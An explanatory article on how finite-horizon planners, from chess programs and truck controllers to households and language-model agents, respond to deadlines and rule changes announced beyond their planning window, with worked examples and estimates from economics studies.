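# How finite-horizon agents respond to deadlines and rule changes announced beyond their horizon

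## Planning horizons, value functions and announced changes

A finite-horizon agent works out the consequences of its actions for a limited number of steps. It either ignores anything later or scores it with a rough estimate. Chess programs and many industrial controllers choose their actions this way, and some economists now model households and firms similarly. The limit matters when someone announces a change for a later date, such as a tax that begins next year, a ban on a type of equipment, or a day on which an operator will switch the agent off. If that date is beyond the agent's horizon, the announcement may not change its present behaviour at all, even though the agent believes it.

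### The planning window

An "agent" here is anything that chooses actions repeatedly, whether a person, a firm or a program. At each time step, the agent observes its *state* (a description of its situation), chooses an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went. The action also influences the next state. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent with an endless future cannot just add up its rewards, because the sum may be infinite and a reward in the distant future would count as much as one today. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps counts as 8.1.

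The *planning horizon*, k, is the number of future steps whose consequences the agent works out before it acts. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Planning Horizon*, gives the example of a dog that runs to its owner when called to get a reward a little later. The dog plausibly does nothing for a reward a few months away, whereas people work now to get a holiday next year.

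An agent that stops planning after k steps still needs some way to compare the situations in which its plans would leave it. The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent can expect from that state onwards, and a *terminal value function*, V, is an estimate of that number for the states at the end of the window. At step t the agent chooses the plan that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+k}\gamma^{\tau-t}\,r_\tau+\gamma^{k+1}\,V(s_{t+k+1})\right]$$

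where $r_\tau$ is the reward at step τ, $s_{t+k+1}$ is the state that the plan reaches, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over whatever is uncertain. The economist Michael Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, gives households an objective of this form. The rewards are the utility of their spending in periods t to t+k, and V is the value of the wealth they would carry into the period after that.

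The agent finds its best plan, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. It is called a *sliding-window agent* because its planning window moves forward with each step. Engineers call the method model predictive control. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the combination of a rolling, truncated horizon and an approximate terminal value has been folklore in control and operations research since the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers tend to minimise costs, as Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) do in their survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, whereas economists maximise rewards. The two formulations differ only in sign.

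The last term of the objective can determine the decision. Consider a factory with k = 1 and γ = 0.9 that can either overhaul its old furnace, for a reward of 1 now and 1 in the next step, or run it hard, for a reward of 3 now and nothing in the next step. From experience, the factory values an overhauled furnace at 5 and a worn-out one at 2. Overhauling scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95 and running the furnace hard scores 3 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.62, so the factory overhauls. Now suppose the government has announced a ban on such furnaces from step t+2, the first step outside the window. Either furnace will then be worth nothing, so the true totals are 1.9 for overhauling and 3 for running it hard. A factory that still relies on the old values will choose the worse option and overhaul a furnace that it has to scrap two steps later.

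In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) built a highway controller that plans a truck's speed and lane changes over a short window, and tested it in simulation. With a single-step window (k = 0) and a terminal value of zero, 86% of 100 test drives ended in a collision, because the controller gained nothing by braking behind a slow vehicle until the gap was already small. With a terminal value learned from simulated driving, the same window produced no collisions. Planning one more step also eliminated collisions without a learned value, so a longer window and a better terminal value are partly substitutes. Using three steps with the learned value gave the lowest cost, 329 per step, against 754 for five steps with a terminal value of zero.

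Hamze and colleagues also state that if V equals the true optimal value, a window of any length leads to the same choices as planning over the whole future. The result requires the same discount factor inside the window and in V. It covers only the problem without constraints, because nobody can compute the target exactly when constraints apply beyond the horizon. A rule announced for a later date is such a constraint.

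### Why a chess program stops its search

Chess has fixed rules, no hidden information and a finite number of positions, so in principle a machine could plan to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary with the right move for every position would avoid the search, but it would need about 10^43 entries.

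Shannon proposed instead to search a few moves ahead and then score the position with a formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1; each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. He described the smaller coefficients as his own rough estimates. He also saw that a search that stops after White captures a queen, but before Black recaptures, would count White a whole queen ahead. He therefore proposed following such exchanges until the position is quiet and only then applying the formula.

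Later programs learned the formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program with a neural network that estimates the expected result of the game from any position. Its designers trained the network on 44 million games that the program played against itself, in which it simulated 800 continuations before each move. Good value estimates let AlphaZero search far less than its opponent Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

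Even so, 44 million games are a tiny sample. At a hundred positions each, they contain fewer than 10^10 of Shannon's 10^43 positions. Almost every position at the edge of a search is therefore new, and its value has to be estimated from its resemblance to training positions. Woodford concludes more generally that a value function learned by averaging over experience must classify situations coarsely, by a limited set of features, because no body of experience is large enough to average over every distinct case. Shannon's formula literally uses a limited set of features. AlphaZero's network takes the complete board as its input, so its coarseness lies in the function that training produced, but there is still no reason for its estimate to reflect a distinction that never affected the outcome of a training game.

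A search can use every detail of the present situation, including very recent ones, but the computation required grows very quickly with depth. A value function needs almost no computation to give an estimate, but it leaves out much of the detail. Woodford argues that people who face complicated decisions over time combine the two as the best game programs do, and he models households and firms this way. His one large simplification is to use the same search depth of k periods for every line, whereas a real chess program searches some lines more deeply than others.

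### Three different limits

The phrase "finite horizon" covers three different limits, and an agent's response to an announcement depends on which of them it has.

The sliding window limits what the agent computes. Events beyond the window may still matter to the agent, but only V represents them. Lattimore and Hutter analyse the bare version, which gives full weight to the next H steps and none to the rest. In their example, the agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows with each step of waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent with a two-step window always prefers to wait one step and then collect. It makes the same choice again at the next step, so it waits for ever and receives nothing. They add that such failures seem rare among game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

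The agent described in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) sums its utility up to and including step m and is indifferent to anything afterwards, though it may be able to predict step m+1 perfectly well. Unlike the waiting agent, a *fixed-end agent* like this one has no reason to revise its plans merely because time has passed, since m does not change. However, the number of steps left does change, and a sensible course of action with fifty steps left may be a poor one with two.

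Discounting gives later rewards less weight but sets no cutoff. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* identifies as the time scale that a discount factor introduces. This *effective horizon* is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The name is slightly misleading, because at γ = 0.95 about 36% of the total weight still lies beyond step 20. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, among rules that weight a reward only by its delay, geometric discounting is the only one under which an agent never goes back on its own plan. Such an agent can still be too short-sighted. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every effective horizon, some task requires a longer one.

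Suppose the government tells three factories at step 0 that, from step 60 onwards, each factory will pay a levy of 10 for every step in which it runs its old furnace.

- The sliding-window factory, with k = 20 and a value function learned before the levy, plans as if nothing had happened until step 40, when step 60 first falls inside its window.
- The fixed-end factory, whose managers count profits only up to step 50, never responds; had they counted up to step 100, they would have included 41 steps of levy in their plans from step 0.
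- The discounting factory, with γ = 0.95 and no limit on its computation, responds at step 0, but weakly, because the first payment of 10 counts as only 0.46 at that distance and the whole endless stream of payments as about 9.

The first two factories behave identically for forty steps, but they call for different treatment. More computing power or a corrected value function would make the sliding-window factory act sooner, but would make no difference to the factory whose managers stop counting at step 50. A larger levy would change the discounting factory's behavior but would not affect the other two at step 0. Real agents often have more than one of these limits, and the objective above includes both a window and a discount factor.

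### Announced rules and learned rules

Every change of this kind has an *announcement date*, the step at which the agent is told of the change, and an *effective date*, the step at which the change begins to apply. For the factories these were steps 0 and 60. An agent that plans over the whole future can start to adapt at the announcement date, while one that learns only from experience cannot start until the effective date, when the first levy falls due. A sliding-window agent combines planning with learning from experience, so it can use the announcement in its planning but not, at least at first, in its value function.

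AlphaZero illustrates this division. Silver and colleagues gave the search the rules of chess, which it applies to every continuation it simulates, while the value network learned its estimates from games played under those rules. One rule sets a kind of deadline by making the game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. If tournament organisers cut the limit to thirty, a programmer could change the search in minutes, and it would then count every simulated line that reached thirty such moves as a draw. The positions at the edge of the search would still be scored by a network trained under the fifty-move limit. That network receives the count of these moves as an input, but it learned how the count affects the result from games in which reaching thirty did not cause a draw.

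The same example shows that a value function can reflect a dated rule only if its inputs include a clock. A rule that starts at step 60 makes the environment change with time, and Reiter and colleagues note that the standard framework can describe such an environment if a clock is added to the state. Without a clock, the value function must give an old furnace the same score at step 10 and at step 59. Even with a clock, the agent needs experience, real or simulated, in which the date made a difference.

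Woodford builds this asymmetry into his model of the economy, and his predictions about announced monetary policy depend on it. In the model, a central bank announcement is part of the state, and households use it to work out interest rates and prices within their k periods, but their value function does not depend on it. Woodford defends this assumption by arguing that nobody has been able to learn from experience what an untried policy brings, and he adds that his method would allow a richer value function. Islah and Light (2025), in *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, make a similar division without a learned value function. Their agents forecast prices and interest rates for N periods and assume that these stay constant afterwards, so a policy change alters their forecasts only within those N periods.

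The truck controller shows a small case of the same mismatch. Hamze and colleagues trained its value network on perfect observations, then ran the planner with noisy ones under a rule that widened the safety distance to allow for the noise. With a two-step window, the cost per step rose from 257 to 585, which they attribute to the network not having been trained on the wider distances. With a three-step window, the cost fell from 1,015 to 329 because the wider distances also prevented occasional collisions. A value function learned under other rules can therefore do harm or very little harm, depending on how much of the new rule the window covers.

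## Finding out how far ahead an agent looks

Whether an agent responds to a date depends on its planning horizon, k, which is undocumented for most agents. There are three ways to find it. One can read it from the agent's design, which requires access to the program. One can announce changes at different distances and see which of them alter what the agent does now, which requires an agent one can experiment on. Or one can fit a model of planning to a record of the agent's choices. This requires only data, so economists use it for households and firms, but the answer depends heavily on the model's other assumptions.

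### Reading the horizon from the design

An engineer who builds a model predictive controller chooses the length of its control window, so k is a setting. A chess program's search depth is less definite, because it varies from one line of play to another.

An agent's discount factor doesn't reveal its planning horizon, k, because the effective horizon implied by the discount factor can be far longer. In *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2020) fit a model of the US economy and use a discount factor of 0.995 per quarter in their examples. This implies an effective horizon of 200 quarters, or 50 years, yet they estimate that about half of all households and firms plan only for the current quarter.

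Episode length causes similar confusion. Engineers often train reinforcement learning agents in episodes, runs that stop after a fixed number of steps. An agent that learns to maximise its reward within 100 steps may have no reason to care about step 101, which would make it a fixed-end agent. But we can't tell from the episode length how many of those 100 steps the agent works out before it acts.

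Even an agent's actual search depth is only an upper bound on how far ahead an event can be and still affect its behaviour. In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018) programmed artificial players for a game in which one player invests money with another over ten rounds. Players that planned nine rounds ahead behaved almost exactly like players that planned seven rounds ahead, although planning nine rounds took twice as long. The players planned by simulating possible continuations of the game. With 25,000 simulations, the probabilities of the nine-round planner's first move came within about 0.1 of their final values. A planner that ran far fewer simulations would have the same nominal depth, but its moves would depend more on chance.

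Hula and colleagues also prove that some players gain nothing from planning. The player who receives the investment decides how much of it to return. If this player assumes that its repayments don't affect later investments, its best repayment is the same for every k, so even a horizon of seven rounds in its design would not affect its behavior.

### Announcing a change at different distances

The most direct experiment is to run the agent twice from the same state and, in only one of the runs, announce a change that takes effect d steps later. If the agent's next action differs between the runs, something d steps away has affected it. The experimenter then repeats the comparison with other values of d and looks for the largest one at which the announcement still changes the action. If the agent is a program, the experimenter can also fix the random numbers so that only the announcement differs.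 An experiment on people needs a comparison group in place of the second run.

The size of the stakes matters in this test. Suppose a factory can buy a part at step 0 for a price p. The part earns 1 at each step from step 1 until a ban on the factory's furnace takes effect at step d. The factory plans with k = 5, does not discount and gives the part no value after its window. Without a ban, the part earns 5 within the window. With a ban at step 5 or earlier, it earns d − 1.

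- At a price of 2.5, the factory buys the part unless the ban starts by step 3, so the largest distance at which the announcement matters is 3.
- At a price of 4.5, the factory declines the part for every ban up to step 5, so the test gives the correct horizon of 5.
- At a price of 5.5, the factory never buys the part, so no announcement makes any difference.

A factory with k = 10 would also give a result of 3 at the lowest price, 2.5, but at a price of 9.5 it would respond to a ban at step 10. An experimenter who ran the test only at 2.5 would conclude that the two factories are equally short-sighted. A single test gives a lower bound on k, and the bound is tight only if the agent is nearly indifferent between its options. The experimenter should try several prices and take the largest distance found.

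The test also requires that the agent have a reason to act early. If the factory could replace its furnace overnight at no extra cost, even an agent that plans over the whole future would wait until the last step. More generally, there may be a forecast horizon, a time beyond which nothing could change the present decision, and the test cannot measure foresight past it.

The largest distance at which an announcement changes the agent's present action can also be greater than k. This happens when the agent's terminal value function takes the announcement as an input, so that a change outside the window can affect what the agent does now. The distinction hardly matters to someone setting a date, who only needs to know the distance at which an announcement works. It matters more to someone who wants to improve the agent, because lengthening the window and improving the value function are different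 repairs.

Repeating the whole test later helps distinguish a sliding-window agent from a fixed-end agent. A factory that always plans 20 steps ahead gives the same result at step 0 and at step 30. A factory whose managers count profits only up to step 50 could respond at step 0 to a change 50 steps away, but at step 30 only to changes up to 20 steps away. One round of testing at step 30 could not distinguish these factories.

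### Fitting a planning model to choices

If nobody can experiment on the agent, its past choices may still reveal k. The analyst writes down the rewards available in each situation and works out how good each action would have looked to an agent with k = 0, k = 1, k = 2 and so on. The best estimate is the k that makes the observed choices most probable. Since people do not always choose the option that looks best to them, the usual formula makes better options only more likely:

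$$P_k(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_k(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_k(b)}}$$

Here $Q_k(a)$ is the total reward that a k-step planner expects after action a, and β measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. Hula and colleagues use β = 1/3, so an action that looks three units better than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen.

They applied this method to a standard experiment called the trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. The model gives each player a horizon of 0, 2 or 7 rounds, where 2 represents horizons of one to three rounds and 7 represents horizons of four to nine. The model does not discount future payoffs, so a short horizon cannot be confused with impatience. Each player also has one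 of three levels of "guilt" (a dislike of ending up with more than the partner) and a level of sophistication in reasoning about what the partner thinks.

A player's horizon shows in how long it can keep up a strategy. A self-interested trustee with a horizon of 7 returns more than a fair share in the early rounds, which persuades the investor to send larger amounts, and exploits the investor later. A trustee with a horizon of 2 tries this too but starts taking profits too soon, because it doesn't plan as far as the rounds in which trust would have paid off. The investor's horizon also matters. In the simulations, an investor who could reason about the trustee's deception but planned only two rounds ahead still lost money to a far-sighted trustee for almost the entire game.

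Hula and colleagues then fitted the model to 195 real pairs. The investors were healthy volunteers, while the trustees came from several groups, including people with borderline personality disorder. The model gave the observed choices an average probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five categories of action. Investors paired with trustees who had borderline personality disorder, or with healthy trustees of lower socio-economic status, had significantly shorter fitted horizons than investors paired with anonymous healthy trustees.

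These investors' choices alone cannot show whether they planned less far ahead. Before fitting the real data, the researchers simulated 2,025 games between players with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters from the moves. The most frequent error was to classify an investor with a horizon of 7 as having a horizon of 2 when the trustee had a horizon of 2. A far-sighted investor gains nothing from long plans with a partner who abandons every strategy after two rounds, so far-sighted and short-sighted investors make the same choices. Hula and colleagues think that real investors may stop planning far ahead when they meet such a partner, because planning takes so much effort.

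An estimate of k therefore depends on the situation in which it was measured. To predict whether a factory will respond to a ban, an analyst should measure the factory's horizon on investment decisions, preferably in a period when planning ahead would have been useful. The recovery check is also worth copying, since there is little point in estimating the horizon of real agents with a method that cannot recover the known horizon of simulated ones.

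### Estimates for US households and firms

Gust and colleagues had less direct evidence. They fitted Woodford's model, in which households and firms plan k quarters ahead, to quarterly US data on output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1966 to 2007. Because these data don't show individual horizons, Gust and colleagues estimated k from how total spending and prices move together with interest rates over time.

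The main version of the model assumes that the share of households and firms that plan k quarters beyond the current one is (1−ρ)ρ^k, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 estimated from the data. The average estimate of ρ in the baseline version is 0.50, so 50% plan only for the current quarter, 25% for the current and next quarter, 12.5% for three quarters, and about 0.4% for longer than two years. These shares depend on the version of the model. In a version that lets households and firms learn at different speeds, ρ rises to 0.69, so about 31% plan only for the current quarter and 5% plan beyond two years. Most horizons are under a year in both versions.

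The geometric pattern is also an assumption, chosen mainly because it keeps the equations simple. Gust and colleagues therefore tried versions in which everyone has the same horizon. They compared the models using the log marginal density, which measures how probable the data are under each model, averaged over its possible parameter values. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds between two models by a factor of about 2.7.

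| Model | Log marginal density |
|---|---|
| Everyone plans for the current quarter only (k = 0) | −718.12 |
| Everyone plans for the current and next quarter (k = 1) | −710.57 |
| Everyone has k = 2 | −714.90 |
| Everyone has k = 3 | −722.97 |
| Everyone has k = 4 | −725.57 |
| Geometric mixture of horizons | −714.59 |
| Unlimited horizon, constant trends | −753.63 |
| Unlimited horizon, separately drifting trends | −712.52 |

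The version with k = 1 for everyone fits slightly better than the mixture. If both had seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds would now be about 56 to 1 in favour of k = 1. So the data provide no evidence that horizons vary between households in the way the mixture assumes, although they could vary in other ways.

The last two rows matter more for anyone using the estimates. The standard model with unlimited foresight fits very badly, but mostly, it seems, because it struggles with the long rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. In the finite-horizon model, slowly changing value functions produce such trends. When Gust and colleagues let trends drift for unexplained reasons in a model with far-sighted agents, it fit about as well as the finite-horizon model. It needed three additional sources of random disturbance to do so, which counts in favor of the finite-horizon model.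 However, someone who thinks the inflation trends had other causes could accept these results and still believe that households plan far ahead.

In the journal version of the study, *Short-Term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2022) again find that the finite-horizon model outperforms versions with rational expectations and other behavioural models. Both versions of the study concern how spending and pricing respond to the state of the whole economy. A firm that ignores next year's interest rates when it sets a price may still plan a new plant ten years ahead, so a regulator should not assume that firms look only one quarter ahead when they invest in equipment.

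### Dates that households knew in advance

Some public policies resemble the experiment with announced changes. Between January 2014 and June 2016, unemployment benefits in most US states stopped after six months, so recipients could know from the start when their income would fall. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, followed 182,000 households that received benefits through JPMorgan Chase accounts. A household that plans several months ahead should save a little each month while on benefits, so that it doesn't have to cut spending sharply when they end.

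On average, households did not do this. Spending on nondurable goods and services fell by 6% when unemployment began, by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted, and then by 12% in the month they ran out. Grocery spending fell by 16% at that point and drugstore spending by 15%, so households were cutting necessities and not just putting off large purchases. Spending stayed lower for at least five months.

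Florida offers a test with an earlier deadline, because unemployment benefits there lasted only four months. Spending fell sharply after the fourth month instead of the sixth, which rules out the explanation that something else happens to the unemployed after half a year. The drop came when benefits ended, with almost no sign of it in the months before.

A shortage of money does not explain the pattern. A household that cannot borrow may be unable to spend more before its income rises, but it can prepare for a fall just by saving. In New Jersey, many people received their last pay cheque and first benefit payment at almost the same time, so average income rose by 10% for a month and then fell. Spending also rose and then fell. People seem to have spent much of the extra money immediately, even though they had just lost their jobs.

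Households vary a good deal around these averages. The model that best fits Ganong and Noel's data combines patient households, which reduce their spending gradually, with households that spend roughly what they receive each month. They estimate that the second kind make up about a third of those still on benefits when the benefits end. The share of remaining recipients who found a job also rose before the date, from 19% in the month before benefits ran out to 26% in the last month of benefits. The date may therefore have affected job search a little before it affected spending, but the rise in job-finding is far too small to explain the drop in spending.

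A German tax change gives a different impression. The government cut value-added tax by three percentage points for the second half of 2020, with the old rate due to return in January. Bachmann, Born and colleagues (2025), in *A Temporary VAT Cut as Unconventional Fiscal Policy*, studied the effect on spending using surveys and shop scanner data. Spending on durable goods, such as furniture, rose among people who thought shops had passed the tax cut on to customers, relative to people who did not. Spending on semi-durable goods rose by less. This is what we would expect if people bought early to avoid the later price rise, because durable goods are easy to buy early.

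The German evidence for foresight is weaker than it may seem, because the cut also made goods cheaper immediately. Someone with k = 0 would buy more at the lower price without considering January. A tax rise announced in advance would be a cleaner test, because it doesn't change today's prices and gives only people who look ahead a reason to buy early.

If the German buyers did look ahead, their behaviour need not contradict the American results. Buying a washing machine in December instead of February takes one decision and saves a visible amount of money, whereas preparing for benefits to end means spending less every month for half a year. A person could be equally aware of both dates and prepare for only one, which is another reason to test an agent on the kind of action that the date will require.

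### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as editing a file or ordering stock. Researchers have to infer its horizon from its behaviour, because it usually has no search depth they can look up. Its context length limits how much text it can take in, and its turn budget limits how many actions it can take, but neither number is k. The agent may also write out a ten-step plan in one situation and consider only the next action in another.

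Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, built 3,300 environments that would suit such a test, although they built them mainly for training. They started from mathematical decision problems with several periods, such as ordering stock for a warehouse with limited space, and computed reference solutions. A language model then turned each problem into a realistic scenario with tools that an agent can use. The score is

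$$r=\frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0}$$

where u is what the agent achieves, $u_0$ is the result of a simple default policy and $u^*$ is the best possible result for someone who knows everything about the problem. Scores below 0 count as 0. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had an average score of 0.204 across five families of problems, which rose to 0.815 after training on three of them.

Shen and colleagues have evidence that the original model's score of 0.204 did not come from an inability to see the later consequences of its orders. Models did much better when given the same problems in full, with all the parameters, than when they had to discover the parameters and act step by step. The later periods were just as important in both forms. Most of the difference that training could remove came from the interaction, which includes asking for the right information and making commitments at the right time.

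These environments would allow a more direct measurement. For many of the problems, an experimenter could compute the best action for a planner with k = 1, k = 2 and so on, and see which one the agent most resembles. The experimenter could also tell the agent that the warehouse will lose half its space from period d, and compare its current orders with those of a copy that wasn't told. A third copy should face the smaller warehouse immediately. If that copy doesn't adjust its orders either, the agent has probably not understood the rule, and its failure to prepare for a later date provides no information about its horizon.

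METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by the time a skilled human would need. It shows how much work a model can do before it fails, so it is of little help in finding out how far ahead the model works out consequences.

An agent that considers only the next fault (k = 0) could repair sixty separate faults in a program, a task that might take a person six hours. A chess program that searches twenty moves ahead would fail a five-minute office task. Greater reliability alone can also lengthen the time horizon. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step and any error ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, the number is about 693. The agent can then complete tasks ten times as long, even if it plans no further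 ahead.

METR's time horizon may be loosely related to how far ahead an agent looks, since some long tasks require planning. But a time horizon of several hours doesn't show that an agent will prepare for a rule that starts in several hours.

### Other reasons for ignoring an announcement

An agent that does nothing after an announcement may not look far enough ahead to reach the change, or it may not believe the change will happen, may give later rewards very little weight, or may never have noticed the announcement. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent will do if the experimenter moves the date closer or makes the change larger.

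| Reason for no response | If the date is much closer | If the change is much larger | What else may produce a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date is outside the planning window | A response appears when the date enters the window | Still no response | A longer window |
| Disbelief | Still a weak response | A stronger response, unless the agent thinks the change impossible | A binding commitment to the change |
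| Heavy discounting | The response grows steadily | A stronger response | Moving some of the cost to the present |
| Inattention | No response without a reminder | Perhaps a response, if the size attracts notice | A reminder just before the decision |

Raising the levy from the previous section can show whether an agent discounts heavily or has a short window. The discounting factory responded only weakly to a levy of 10 that was 60 steps away, but a levy of about 217 at the same distance matters as much to it as a levy of 10 that starts today. The sliding-window factory will ignore even the larger levy until step 40, because it still uses a stale value function, which it learned under the old rules.

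Disbelief is also easy to confuse with discounting, because a factory that gives the levy a one-in-ten chance treats a levy of 10 roughly as it would treat a certain levy of 1. But doubt need not shrink as the date approaches, as the effect of discounting does. If the factory still hardly responds when the levy is one step away, disbelief or inattention is more likely than discounting. In an earlier study of monetary policy, Gust and colleagues found that doubt about the Federal Reserve's promises on future interest rates could have been an important reason why those promises had less effect than expected.

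These causes are hard to separate using aggregate data. Gust and colleagues compare their finite-horizon model with one by Xavier Gabaix, in which people's forecasts are distorted, and one by George-Marios Angeletos and Chen Lian, in which people's expectations depend on how they think others will respond. All three lead to very similar equations, in which expected future conditions influence spending and prices today less than they would with full foresight, so a weak response to future conditions would not by itself distinguish a short horizon from the alternatives. The finite-horizon model fits better mainly because it produces slow trends, which the other two lack.

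The household studies have a milder form of the same difficulty. The rules on benefits were fixed, so few recipients can have doubted that payments would stop, but some may have been too confident that they would have a job by then. Those recipients would have saved too little even if they looked a year ahead. In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, an earlier draft of their study, Ganong and Noel (2017) also said that a model with inattentive consumers could match the data. The later version emphasises present bias, which means giving the present extra weight over every later date. A model with consumers who discount the future so heavily that they are effectively short-sighted fits almost as well.

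An offer of automatic saving that starts next month could help separate these cases. A present-biased person who knows that benefits will end may accept, because the sacrifice is not immediate. A person who plans only for the current month has no reason to accept or refuse, since both the sacrifice and the gain fall outside that month. In Germany, people's response depended on whether they thought prices had fallen, so an estimate of k from the whole population would have mixed some well-informed planners with people who did not know there was anything to plan for.

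It also helps to ask the agent, whether a person or a program, what it expects to happen and when. An agent that gives the wrong date is misinformed, and one that gives the right date but assigns it a low probability doubts that the change will happen then. The question should come after the decision, because asking beforehand reminds the agent and may remove the inattention the test is meant to detect. If the agent knows and believes the date, could have acted earlier and would have gained by doing so, the main explanations left are a short window and heavy discounting. Changing the size of the stakes can separate those two.

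## Predicting the response to a change beyond the horizon

An agent's response to an announcement can often be predicted from little more than its planning horizon. Suppose an agent at step t plans through step t+k, and a change is announced that takes effect at step T. If T is later than t+k, the change affects none of the rewards in the planning window. The only other term in the agent's objective is the terminal value function, V, which the agent learned before the announcement. The agent therefore gives each plan the same score as it would have without the announcement, and chooses the same action. The announcement can first make a difference at step T−k, when step T enters the window.

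This holds only while V stays the same, and experience of the new rule will eventually change it. The agent's situation must also be the same in both cases, which may not be true if other people look further ahead. When a government announces a distant ban on old furnaces, far-sighted firms may start selling theirs, and the price of used furnaces will fall. A short-sighted factory will notice the lower price long before it considers the ban, and may buy more old furnaces as a result.

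The response may also come later than T−k, which is only the earliest possible step. For example, suppose the earlier factory, with k = 20, faces a levy of 10 per step from step 60. It can avoid the levy by buying a new furnace, whose price starts at 20 at step 0 and rises by 0.5 per step. The factory does not discount, and it considers the two furnaces equally good apart from the levy. At step 40, the new furnace costs 40, but the window contains only one levy payment of 10. At step 43, it costs 41.5 and the window contains payments totaling 40. The factory buys at step 44, when spending 42 saves it 50 within the window. A factory that planned over the whole future would have bought at step 0 for 20. A levy of 50 per step would have made the short-sighted factory buy at step 40, but no levy starting at step 60 could have made it buy earlier, because its window would not yet have included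 any payments.

### A household that plans k quarters ahead

This reasoning is harder to apply in an economy, because each person's best decision depends on what everyone else will do. A household in Woodford's 2018 model must forecast its income, inflation and the interest rate to plan its spending up to quarter t+k. Its income in quarter t+j depends on how much other households spend then. If they also plan k quarters ahead, their spending in quarter t+j will depend on their plans up to quarter t+j+k, which is outside the first household's window.

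Woodford avoids this by having the household assume that nobody will ever look past quarter t+k. It expects people in quarter t+1 to plan k−1 quarters ahead, people in quarter t+2 to plan k−2 quarters ahead, and so on. Similarly, a chess program that searches six moves deep works out the reply to its first move by searching only the remaining five. The household assumes the same about its own future decisions, as Woodford (2020) makes explicit in *Stabilization Policy when Planning Horizons are Finite*. The assumption is wrong, because next quarter everyone will again plan k quarters ahead.

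The household can now work backwards from quarter t+k, the last in its window. It first works out what people with a horizon of 0 would do in that quarter, given V and the quarter's interest rate. It uses the answer to work out what people with a horizon of 1 would do in quarter t+k−1, and continues until it reaches the present quarter and a horizon of k. Firms that reconsider their prices solve a similar problem.

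For small changes in policy, Woodford approximates all this with linear equations. Let $x^j_t$ stand for output and inflation in quarter t, measured as deviations from normal, when everyone has horizon j. Let $u_t$ be the deviation of monetary policy from normal. If there is no uncertainty and the central bank does not change how it reacts to the economy, then

$$x^0_t=Nu_t,\qquad x^j_t=Nu_t+Mx^{j-1}_{t+1}$$

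where the matrix N gives the effect of this quarter's policy and the matrix M gives the effect of the conditions that people expect next quarter. Substituting the equations into each other gives

$$x^k_t=Nu_t+MNu_{t+1}+M^2Nu_{t+2}+\dots+M^kNu_{t+k}$$

Policy in quarter t+k+1 does not appear in this sum. Suppose the central bank promises in quarter t to keep the interest rate low until quarter T and then return it to normal. Moving T later increases output and inflation today until T = t+k+1, at which point the low rate covers the whole window. Extending the promise further, or making it permanent, has no additional effect today.

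The effect also stays constant at first, because households make the same decision every quarter as long as the low rate covers their whole window. They begin to cut back only when the end of the promised low rate falls within that window. A household with k = 4 therefore responds identically to a ten-year rule and a permanent one for the first nine years.

### The forward guidance puzzle

Economists call a central bank's promises about future interest rates *forward guidance*. In the standard model, where people have unlimited foresight, the sum above continues until the promise ends. Its later terms can be larger than its earlier ones if the central bank holds the interest rate fixed regardless of inflation. Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. When people expect a boom in ten years, they expect prices to rise before then, so the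 real rate falls in every quarter until then and they spend more today.

To see how quickly this grows, we can put the values from Gust and colleagues' examples into Woodford's equations. The examples use the discount factor of 0.995 per quarter, a coefficient of 1 for the response of spending to the real interest rate, and a coefficient of 0.01 for the response of inflation to output. The equations then give the percentage increase in output today if the central bank promises to keep its annual interest rate one percentage point below normal.

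| Length of the promise | k = 3 | k = 7 | Unlimited foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 years | 1.03 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 5 years | 1.03 | 2.21 | 8.95 |
| 10 years | 1.03 | 2.21 | 64.9 |

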